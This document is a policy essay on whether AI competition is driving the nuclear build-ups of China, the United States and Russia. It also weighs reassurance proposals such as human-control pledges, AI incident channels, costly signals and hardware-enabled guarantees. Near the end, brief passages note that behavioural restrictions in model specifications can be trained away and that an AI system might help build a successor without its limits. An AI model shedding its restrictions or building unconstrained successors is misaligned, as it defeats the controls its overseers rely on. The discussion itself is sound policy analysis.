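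Chinese military researchers' warnings about American AI may not show that China's leaders are worried about it. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao has written that many top Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. A researcher at a military academy may know even less. Suppose, with invented figures, that such researchers would publish warnings 90% of the time if the leaders were worried and 70% of the time if they were not. A reader who initially put the chance that the leaders were worried at 50% would raise it to only 56% after reading the warnings.

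Specialists who read the same literature also disagree about Chinese leaders' motives. Zhang emphasises the survival of China's forces. Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) also reports that Chinese officials want China and the United States to stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear issues. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes survivability as a constant concern in Chinese writings, even though fixed silos are a poor way to survive a disarming strike. Other experts attribute the silos to a desire for status or superiority.

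If politics matters most, new American technology may change Chinese and Russian fears less than the theory predicts. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, finds that domestic factors and long-standing distrust make both countries' perceptions of threat "relatively inelastic". A government that already expects the worst has little room to become more afraid when its rival invests in AI, and it would also be slow to relax if the rival stopped.

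Purchasing records offer a partial check, since armed forces usually pay for what they take seriously. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied show what the Chinese military wants its own AI to do, but less about what it fears, because a commander might want better sensors for attack, defence or both. China Brief warns that its analysis has limited predictive power because Beijing is so secretive about its nuclear build-up and its plans for AI in nuclear systems. Historians of SDI could eventually check Soviet warnings against Kataev's papers, but outsiders have no comparable records from Beijing.

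## What nuclear-armed states have done so far

What states build is a further check on what their experts write. Silos and submarines are expensive, and satellites can photograph many of them. Their timing can also rule out some explanations, even when a government keeps its reasons secret, because a response cannot come before its cause. Nuclear-armed states have kept expanding and replacing their weapons throughout the AI boom, but they planned much of this before the boom began, and a rival's AI is seldom the best explanation.

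| Date | Event | Link with a rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Vladimir Putin presents new Russian nuclear weapons | None stated; he blamed American missile defences |
| March 2020 | China starts building three large silo fields | None documented |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | Direct |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the public AI boom begins | – |
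| January 2025 | President Trump orders the missile defence later called Golden Dome | None stated |
| May 2025 | India and Pakistan fight for four days | Poorly documented |
| February 2026 | New START expires | None documented |
| September 2026 | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models | Direct |
| September 2026 | The Pentagon announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | AI-related, but for conventional forces |

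Chinese planners could have worried about AI before work on the new silos began. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to sort through drone video, and Lieber and Press warned that better data processing was exposing hidden missiles. But Zhang dates the decision about the scale of the new force to 2015 and 2016, before either. If AI has influenced China's build-up, it has more likely affected later choices, such as how many silos China fills, how fast it makes warheads and how quickly it can fire them.

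### China's silos, warheads and readiness

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Since March 2020 it has been building silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile. Together, these roughly 350 silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American land-based force. The Pentagon says China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of loading on that scale in commercial satellite images, though loading could have happened without appearing in the images.

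They doubt that any single event caused the build-up. They list several likely motives, including protecting the deterrent from a first strike, getting past missile defences, responding to improvements in American, Russian and Indian forces, and national prestige, but AI is not among them. The three missile fields are deeper inside China than nearly all its other bases for long-range missiles, and out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Their location suggests a worry about conventional attack, which Chinese writers were expressing before they wrote much about AI.

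A government that expected AI to find its mobile launchers might prefer silos, whose locations are already known. China's silos are consistent with this reasoning, but China is also building bases for road-mobile missiles and more missile submarines, both of which depend on hiding.

The rate of warhead production is harder still to connect with AI. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. Growth then slowed sharply, to about 20 warheads in 2025 by independent estimates, just as American AI was improving fastest. The Pentagon still expects China to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, which would require adding about 76 a year. Chinese leaders may fear AI but have been unable to speed up production, because warhead factories take years to expand. Still, given the slowdown, nobody can cite a surge in warheads after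 2022 as the response the theory predicts.

Domestic politics has probably held back China's readiness as well. American intelligence reportedly found in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, and Xi Jinping has removed several leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think the purge makes him unlikely to give the military warheads in normal times.

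Even so, China seems to be cutting the time it needs to launch its missiles. The Pentagon believes China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025 and is moving towards launch on warning. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. The Chinese account did not say whether the unit's missiles were nuclear. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that China may now have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. China used to keep nearly all its warheads in storage.

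This is what one would expect from a state that fears a first strike, but it is unclear whether AI contributes to that fear. The United States and Russia built early-warning systems and kept missiles ready to launch decades before modern AI, so China may be copying them now that it can afford to. Kristensen and colleagues write that the same evidence could mean China wants to disperse its missiles and fire quickly in a crisis, without firing on warning of an attack. They also suggest that a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders less worried about survival, and so less likely to overreact.

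### American modernisation and Golden Dome

The United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile in February 2026, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). That number has barely changed, but the country is replacing almost everything that carries the warheads. The Sentinel missile will replace the Minuteman III, the Columbia-class submarine will replace the Ohio class, and the B-21 bomber will replace the B-2.

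The age of existing weapons explains most of this modernization. The B-21 was already far enough along in 2016 that General Rand was discussing its crew. Progress has also been slow. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, so the Minuteman III will have to serve until at least 2050. They also report that the first Columbia submarine is about 17 months late. A government hurrying to exploit an AI-enabled first strike would presumably move faster. Some smaller projects look more threatening from Beijing or Moscow, such as the B61-13, a bomb meant for hardened and large-area targets.

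Golden Dome is newer, and more closely connected with the fears Chinese and Russian officials express. Trump's January 2025 order called for defences against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include China and Russia. In September 2026 Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, described a smaller system. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to defend against a strike on US leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors and communications.

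The budget supports the more modest description. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over 10 years, or $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon is not paying for a shield against China's whole arsenal. But the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on the design, so outsiders cannot tell what the money will buy. Even a limited shield could worry a rival, as with SDI.

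Space-based interceptors are still some way from deployment in orbit. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025, but Senate majority leader John Thune indicated in September 2026 that another round of special funding for Golden Dome was unlikely. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reaches the same conclusion as most of the technical studies.

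Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without giving the protection it promises. Golden Dome did not cause the arms race already under way, since China's silo fields are almost five years older than Trump's order, but it may still affect how many warheads China puts in them. AI might improve Golden Dome, but Guetlein's list of next-generation technologies, as the Association quotes it, does not include AI. If China responded to Golden Dome, it would be responding mainly to missile defence, and to AI only as a part of it.

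### The end of New START and Russia's new weapons

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that its expiry left the two countries without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. The two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal.

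When the six months ended, Moscow and Washington seemed no closer to an agreement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the Russian newspaper that the two sides were no longer talking and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

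Russian and American accounts of the failure differ. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva blames an American wish to use spare nuclear capacity. Perry World House points to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was still large enough, given China's build-up. Neither account mentions AI. If AI contributed to the treaty's end, it did so indirectly, by adding to the fears behind the Chinese build-up, which in turn worried Washington.

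Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

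The loss of New START may matter more to the argument about AI than the reasons it was lost. Each side declared its deployed forces under the treaty. Kristensen and Korda say its expiry has removed that source of data from public debate. Both governments still have satellites and spies, but each now has less agreed information about the other's missiles, while also knowing little about what the other's AI can do.

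Russia's most unusual weapons are among the clearest cases of a response to a rival's technology, in this case missile defence rather than AI. When Putin presented them in March 2018, he said they were a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited such defences. They include the heavy Sarmat missile, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the underwater drone once known as Status-6. In October 2025 Russia tested Burevestnik over a claimed 14,000 km, in a flight of about 15 hours. The test came nine months after Trump's order on Golden Dome, but Putin had presented the missile almost seven years before that order.

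Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site. Kristensen and Korda blame sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demand for conventional weapons in Ukraine. Russia has used another new missile, Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads and has deployed it in Belarus. The purpose of that deployment has more to do with NATO and the war than with AI.

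### Military AI programmes

Armed forces are adopting AI, but how far they have brought it into nuclear command is less clear. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in his editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to integrate AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), find that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Kristensen and Korda say the usual assumption is that AI's main role in nuclear systems is support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not targeting or launch decisions.

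These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that protects a command network from hackers or predicts when a part will fail counts as AI in nuclear command, but it is much less alarming than software that recommends a strike. Secrecy makes all three accounts uncertain, and Kimball had a reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for new restraints.

The most visible American project is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November, under which the Pentagon aims to have a nominee for commander by 7 January and the command operating by 1 October 2027. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing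 powers if Congress does not act.

The command's stated task is to bring scattered drone programmes together and build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers. Hegseth compared these weapons to the English longbows that defeated heavily armoured French troops at Agincourt in 1415. The memo's mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, includes the phrase "winning the cost exchange" but has no reference to nuclear weapons or China's AI. The war in Ukraine, where both sides have used cheap drones on a huge scale, would be reason enough to create such a command even if China had no AI.

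A Chinese planner who shared the PLA Daily's fear of drone swarms could still see it differently. The command does not exist yet, so nobody can have responded to its capabilities, though China could respond to the announcement.

Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. A rival that doubted official claims about military AI would probably learn more from such a campaign than from a memo, especially about how quickly American forces can identify targets from sensor data. But many of Iran's nuclear facilities are large and fixed, so destroying them would provide little evidence of whether AI can find a moving Chinese launcher.

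### Denying chips and models

AI can also cause mistrust through export controls, when one state alarms another by withholding technology. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department said China used such technology to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

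The controls look defensive to Washington because they deny a potential enemy the means to improve its forces. But chips that can model a nuclear weapon can also be used in a hospital or a bank. A Chinese official could therefore see the controls as an attempt to keep the whole country weak, and Sullivan's words would support that reading. On this path, China only needs to conclude that the United States intends to stay far ahead and begin to question American motives, whether or not it believes that American AI will find its missiles.

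So far China's documented responses to the US chip export controls have been economic. It complained to the World Trade Organization, spent heavily on its own chip industry, and in 2023 began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The US controls cannot explain China's silo fields, which predate them by two and a half years. If the controls had pushed China to build more nuclear weapons, one might expect faster warhead production after 2022, but the Pentagon's figures show a slowdown from 2024.

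American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. A government trying to keep China as weak as possible would be unlikely to allow this. But Washington can withdraw the permission at any time, so Beijing has little reason to rely on it. The commitment problem applies to an American promise to keep selling chips, as it does to a promise not to attack.

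Models have become a second source of friction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) says that in talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

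Washington and Beijing roughly agree on what distillation is but disagree about whether it is an attack, as they do about missile defence. If Washington treats distillation as theft, it has a reason to cut off Chinese access to American models. Beijing would then have to judge the intent behind another American restriction.

Both paths apply to Taiwan, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. China claimed the island long before anyone there made a chip, so AI did not start the dispute, but it could affect how much China would lose in a war. As long as Chinese companies can buy Taiwanese chips, an invasion that wrecked the factories would hurt China's own AI industry. If export controls have already cut China off, it has less to lose, and destroying the factories would hurt the United States more.

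Nuclear use is also easiest to imagine in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat there gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that both countries appear to keep the option of first use open. This link between AI and nuclear danger needs fewer assumptions about future technology than any other, and it does not require AI to be able to find any submarines.

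### How far Chinese models trail

Fear of a decisive American lead makes more sense if the lead is large. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and found that the best model anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) measured a larger gap in October on cybersecurity alone. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney had estimated that China was about six months behind.

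A US lead of three to seven months is far shorter than the two to five years Pimpale allows for disarming a rival. The United States would have barely started on the satellites and drones before China had comparable software to help with its countermeasures, so on these figures a rival has little reason to panic.

The true gap between American and Chinese models may be wider, and so more worrying, than benchmark results indicate. Benchmarks cover only released models, and American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. China's shortage of advanced chips also limits how many copies of a good model it can run at once.

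An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the small gap depends partly on continued access to American models, and an American effort to end distillation could give the United States the large lead that China would have most reason to fear. If the other two are right, such an effort would make less difference.

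### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest there has been to a test of conflict between two nuclear-armed states that both use modern drones and software. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. Both sides used many drones. On 10 May, the day the fighting stopped, Indian missiles hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

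AI's role in these strikes is hard to establish. The Arms Control Association editorial warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It adds, without citing a source, that India "launched such an attack" during the conflict. This could mean that AI chose the targets, or only that India hit something connected with nuclear weapons. A drone or cruise missile can fly to known coordinates without any AI in the modern sense, and the locations of the air bases were well known. Perry World House describes the same strikes without attributing any role to AI.

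The May 2025 conflict shows that conventional weapons can threaten places close to a state's nuclear command within days. A Pakistani officer who wanted a faster or more automated launch system afterwards could justify it by pointing to missiles and geography alone. Pakistan's best-known public response, announced in August 2025, was a new army rocket force command to operate conventional missiles.

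India's nuclear posture may also be changing. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that India, like China, "may now occasionally deploy" a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. Mounted warheads are quicker to use, which can affect crisis stability whatever the reason for mounting them. India has to deter both China and Pakistan, and The Wire's account doesn't connect the change with either rival's AI.

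### No reported strike on an AI programme

By early December 2026 there had been no public report of a military strike by one nuclear-armed state on another's AI programme. This is weak evidence for either side of the debate over MAIM, because supporters could say that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, and critics could say that no government was ever going to risk one.

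The attacks on Iran are an indirect comparison, but they give little reason to expect that an attack on American AI development would succeed. The United States and Israel have tried repeatedly to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and Perry World House judges that they have not so far succeeded. Iran's programme depended on a few specialised sites, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American AI development has far more sites, belongs to rich companies that could rebuild, and is protected by a nuclear deterrent.

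Covert sabotage is harder to rule out. A corrupted training run can look like an ordinary engineering failure, and a company that discovered the cause might hide it from its customers and investors. The attacker would also have reason to stay quiet, unless it meant the sabotage as a warning.

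## Proposals for reassuring rivals and how far they have been tested

A state can try to reassure a nuclear-armed rival about its AI by promising not to use it in certain ways, or by making those uses difficult. These steps will reassure the rival only if it can verify them and if a state seeking dominance would find them harder to take. Inspections can also help a rival plan an attack by revealing where the state's AI runs.

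### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This covers only the final decision to launch. AI could still sift the warning data, estimate the number of incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president could accept the recommendation within minutes without breaking the commitment. The statement also leaves out every use of AI outside nuclear command, including the search for mobile launchers and submarines, which worries Chinese military researchers.

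The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, promising human control over actions critical to both informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. Russia, India and Pakistan joined neither statement.

Outsiders cannot verify promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, since the difference between software that advises and software that launches may be a few lines of code. A state bent on dominance could also keep these promises without giving anything up, because its leaders would want to decide for themselves when to fire. The promises are therefore almost no evidence of a state's intentions. They are still useful for preventing accidents, because each government has its own reasons to comply and so needs less trust in the other.

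The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, applies to military AI in general. It is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, and for armed forces to test their systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States had removed it by November 2023, when other states joined. A surveillance network that met all the declaration's standards could still find a rival's missiles, and would probably do so more reliably than one that fell short of them.

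### What the 2026 talks produced

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is an agreement between the two governments to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents.

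Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list, however, still calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Lonergan points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, but reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. That memorandum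 could matter more to nuclear stability than the AI channel, because officers could use it whether or not AI had caused the alarm.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

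If so, the understanding now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control, and does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even under Bessent's version, a general might comply by giving one order to begin a campaign, even if software then chose the targets. Tracking a missile launcher in peacetime would probably not count as a major operation.

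Both governments also say they want a relationship of "strategic stability". In the Chinese statements, this phrase describes the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement, rather than the nuclear balance. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of an earlier summit in May and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. Its use is therefore not evidence that either government has accepted limits on systems that threaten the other's missiles.

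In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Beijing has to judge American intentions from these restrictions as well as from American promises.

### A precedent at sea

Measures without enforcement have worked before. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of ships they were watching, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and to use agreed signals. The two navies also had to meet every year to review complaints.

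American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without fighting. Relations between the superpowers were already improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement cannot be credited with all of the improvement at sea, but the navies kept using it when relations worsened again. The agreement did not settle disputes about where ships could go, and in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

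The agreement suited encounters at sea unusually well because captains could see and photograph violations, both navies had ships to lose, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. None of these conditions holds for most military AI. The nearest equivalents are rules about visible behaviour, such as how close a drone may come to a warship, or how close a satellite may come to another country's early-warning satellite. Rivals could also promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, but a victim might never detect a breach or be able to prove who was responsible.

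The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, so both navies kept hunting each other's missile submarines even as their surface crews behaved better. An AI incident channel could similarly prevent a war over a misunderstanding without making any state's deterrent less vulnerable.

China and the United States have held their own maritime safety talks since 1998, with less success. A Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often objected that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate close to China, which they want to discourage. They may have a similar objection to rules that make American military AI safer to use. A channel for AI incidents is of little use if one side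 does not answer, and nobody has yet reported testing one in a crisis.

### Protecting AI from attack

Most proposals from researchers aim to prevent an attack on AI projects rather than an accident. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts them into three strategies. A state can deny an attacker success by hardening, hiding or duplicating its AI facilities. It can threaten retaliation, though this is less convincing against sabotage, a cyberattack or an assassination than against a missile strike, because the victim may not know whom to punish. It can also make peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards, such as greater openness or shared technology.

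These strategies can undermine each other. A state that hides its data centres to protect them looks much like one hiding a bid for dominance, while opening them to inspectors makes an attack easier to plan.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on denial. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces as they evolve. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They take their inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when forces that could survive an attack gave their owners less reason to fire first.

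Rideout does not require the United States to trust China, because a country that could absorb an attack on its data centres would have less to fear from a false alarm. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker from China's point of view. Protecting a missile in a silo need not threaten anybody, because the missile is useful mainly for retaliation, but a protected data centre can go on improving the software that looks for Chinese launchers. China would also lose the option of sabotage, which supporters of MAIM want rivals to keep. Even a state bent on dominance would want to adopt Rideout, so the strategy does more to reassure the United States than China.

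Making both countries' nuclear forces more resilient would reassure each of them. China could adopt better decoys for its launchers and more reliable command links without American permission, and these would make an American AI lead less frightening. The United States would have to accept losing some of its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese attack.

Mazarr proposes combining resilience with promises. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI development, and to work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough on their own.

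A promise not to attack cannot be verified in advance. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have made this promise more concrete by exchanging lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several crises. Neither publishes its list, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres in the same way. This would reveal little about the largest ones, which are hard to hide, but it would reveal more if either country followed Mazarr's other advice to conceal and disperse its AI facilities.

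Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI and to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. Both countries can feel safe at the same time if each is content to trail by up to three months, but if each needs a three-month lead to feel safe, at least one will always be trying to catch up.

### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. A state can promise restraint without meaning it, so they look for costly signals. They distinguish four kinds, according to when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The examples of sunk and instalment costs in the table are invented.

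| Kind of cost | Example | Could a state bent on dominance imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: the state pays only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that puts its reputation at risk | Yes, if dominance is worth more than its reputation |
| Sunk: the state pays now, whatever it does later | Destroying some of its own AI chips | Yes |
| Instalment: the state pays later, whatever it does | Funding an international laboratory every year | Yes |
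| Reducible: the state pays now but recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if dominance is worth more than the assets |

Sunk costs, such as destroying one's own chips, fail to reassure rivals because an aggressive state would accept them too. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 5 to a peaceful state and 25 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive state also expects to gain 20 from dominating its rivals later. The peaceful state would destroy chips worth up to 5 to reassure its rivals. The aggressive state could do the same and still come out at least 20 ahead, so a rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of state it faces.

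A deposit is more promising, because a peaceful state gets it back. With a deposit of 8, the aggressive state would still break its promise, but with a deposit of 25 it would lose more than it gained. However, like any penalty in Patell and Guest's account, the deposit could look trivial once AI had made the country far richer. An institution would also have to hold the assets, and it is hard to think of one that a dominant United States could not pressure. Patell and Guest concede that escrow of this kind is well outside normal policy.

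The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how a shift in power and a change of aims can undo a promise without any deception. The United States accepted tight limits on missile defence when the Soviet Union was its equal in nuclear weapons. It withdrew in 2002, under a different president and when it was far stronger than Russia. The withdrawal did not break the treaty, which allowed either party to leave with six months' notice. The limits lasted 30 years, longer than most AI proposals would need to work, but Putin later cited the withdrawal as the reason for Russia's new nuclear weapons.

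An American promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought. A White House pledge that did not bind AI companies might therefore not reassure Beijing.

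Uncertainty makes reassurance easier. In the earlier example, a rival put its risk of being "trampled" at one in eight. If American signals halved the rival's estimate of the chance that Washington would misuse its power, that risk would fall to one in sixteen. The reassurance also only has to last until the rival catches up or finds another advantage. Regular diplomacy helps, even though each statement is easy to make, because rivals can see whether American officials' aims are changing and Washington can get some idea of whether others believe its promises.

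### Building limits into the technology

Instead of relying on promises, a state could give up the ability to break them, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A modest step toward this would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Developers cannot yet make models follow these documents reliably, and anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply train the restriction away.

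Hardware-enabled guarantees are mechanisms attached to AI chips that could, in principle, prevent a system from having certain dangerous capabilities and give a rival some proof of this. Nobody has tested the technology between hostile governments, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might still need "several years" of development.

A working device would solve only part of the problem. China would need to know that the AI systems it could see lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the United States had no others. To check for others, inspectors might have to track most of the country's large computers, including those in secret facilities, which would give them a map of targets. Letting inspectors examine a model closely could also help China copy it.

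General scientific ability is another gap. A system that refused to design weapons might still discover a better sensor, which engineers could then use to find submarines. If the guarantee ruled out every discovery with a military use, few companies would accept it. A system might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but this would be technically very hard, and a mistake or a malicious rule could also be passed on permanently.

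Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would require less of its members, who would only have to make military AI recognisable. They could do this with separate hardware, watermarks that others could check, or particular safety procedures. According to the editors of Kreps and colleagues, companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut others out of valuable markets. States could also help pay for compliance.

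Marking military AI would show an attacker which data centres to hit, though it might also spare the civilian ones. A state bent on dominance could also leave its most important military work unmarked. Politics is just as serious an obstacle, because a cartel that reassured China would have to include Chinese companies, and American policy is now to keep advanced chips away from them.

### Slowing the frontier

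In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted evaluators to work inside the laboratories and government to have the power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause.

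In Powell's model, slower progress would weaken the motive for preventive attack because a gradual shift in power leaves more time to bargain. But Amodei's measures were not designed to reassure Beijing. Evaluators who reported to Washington would give China no independent evidence, and Chinese evaluators would be working close to American trade secrets. A company could also delay one visible training run while continuing other work. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model but continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

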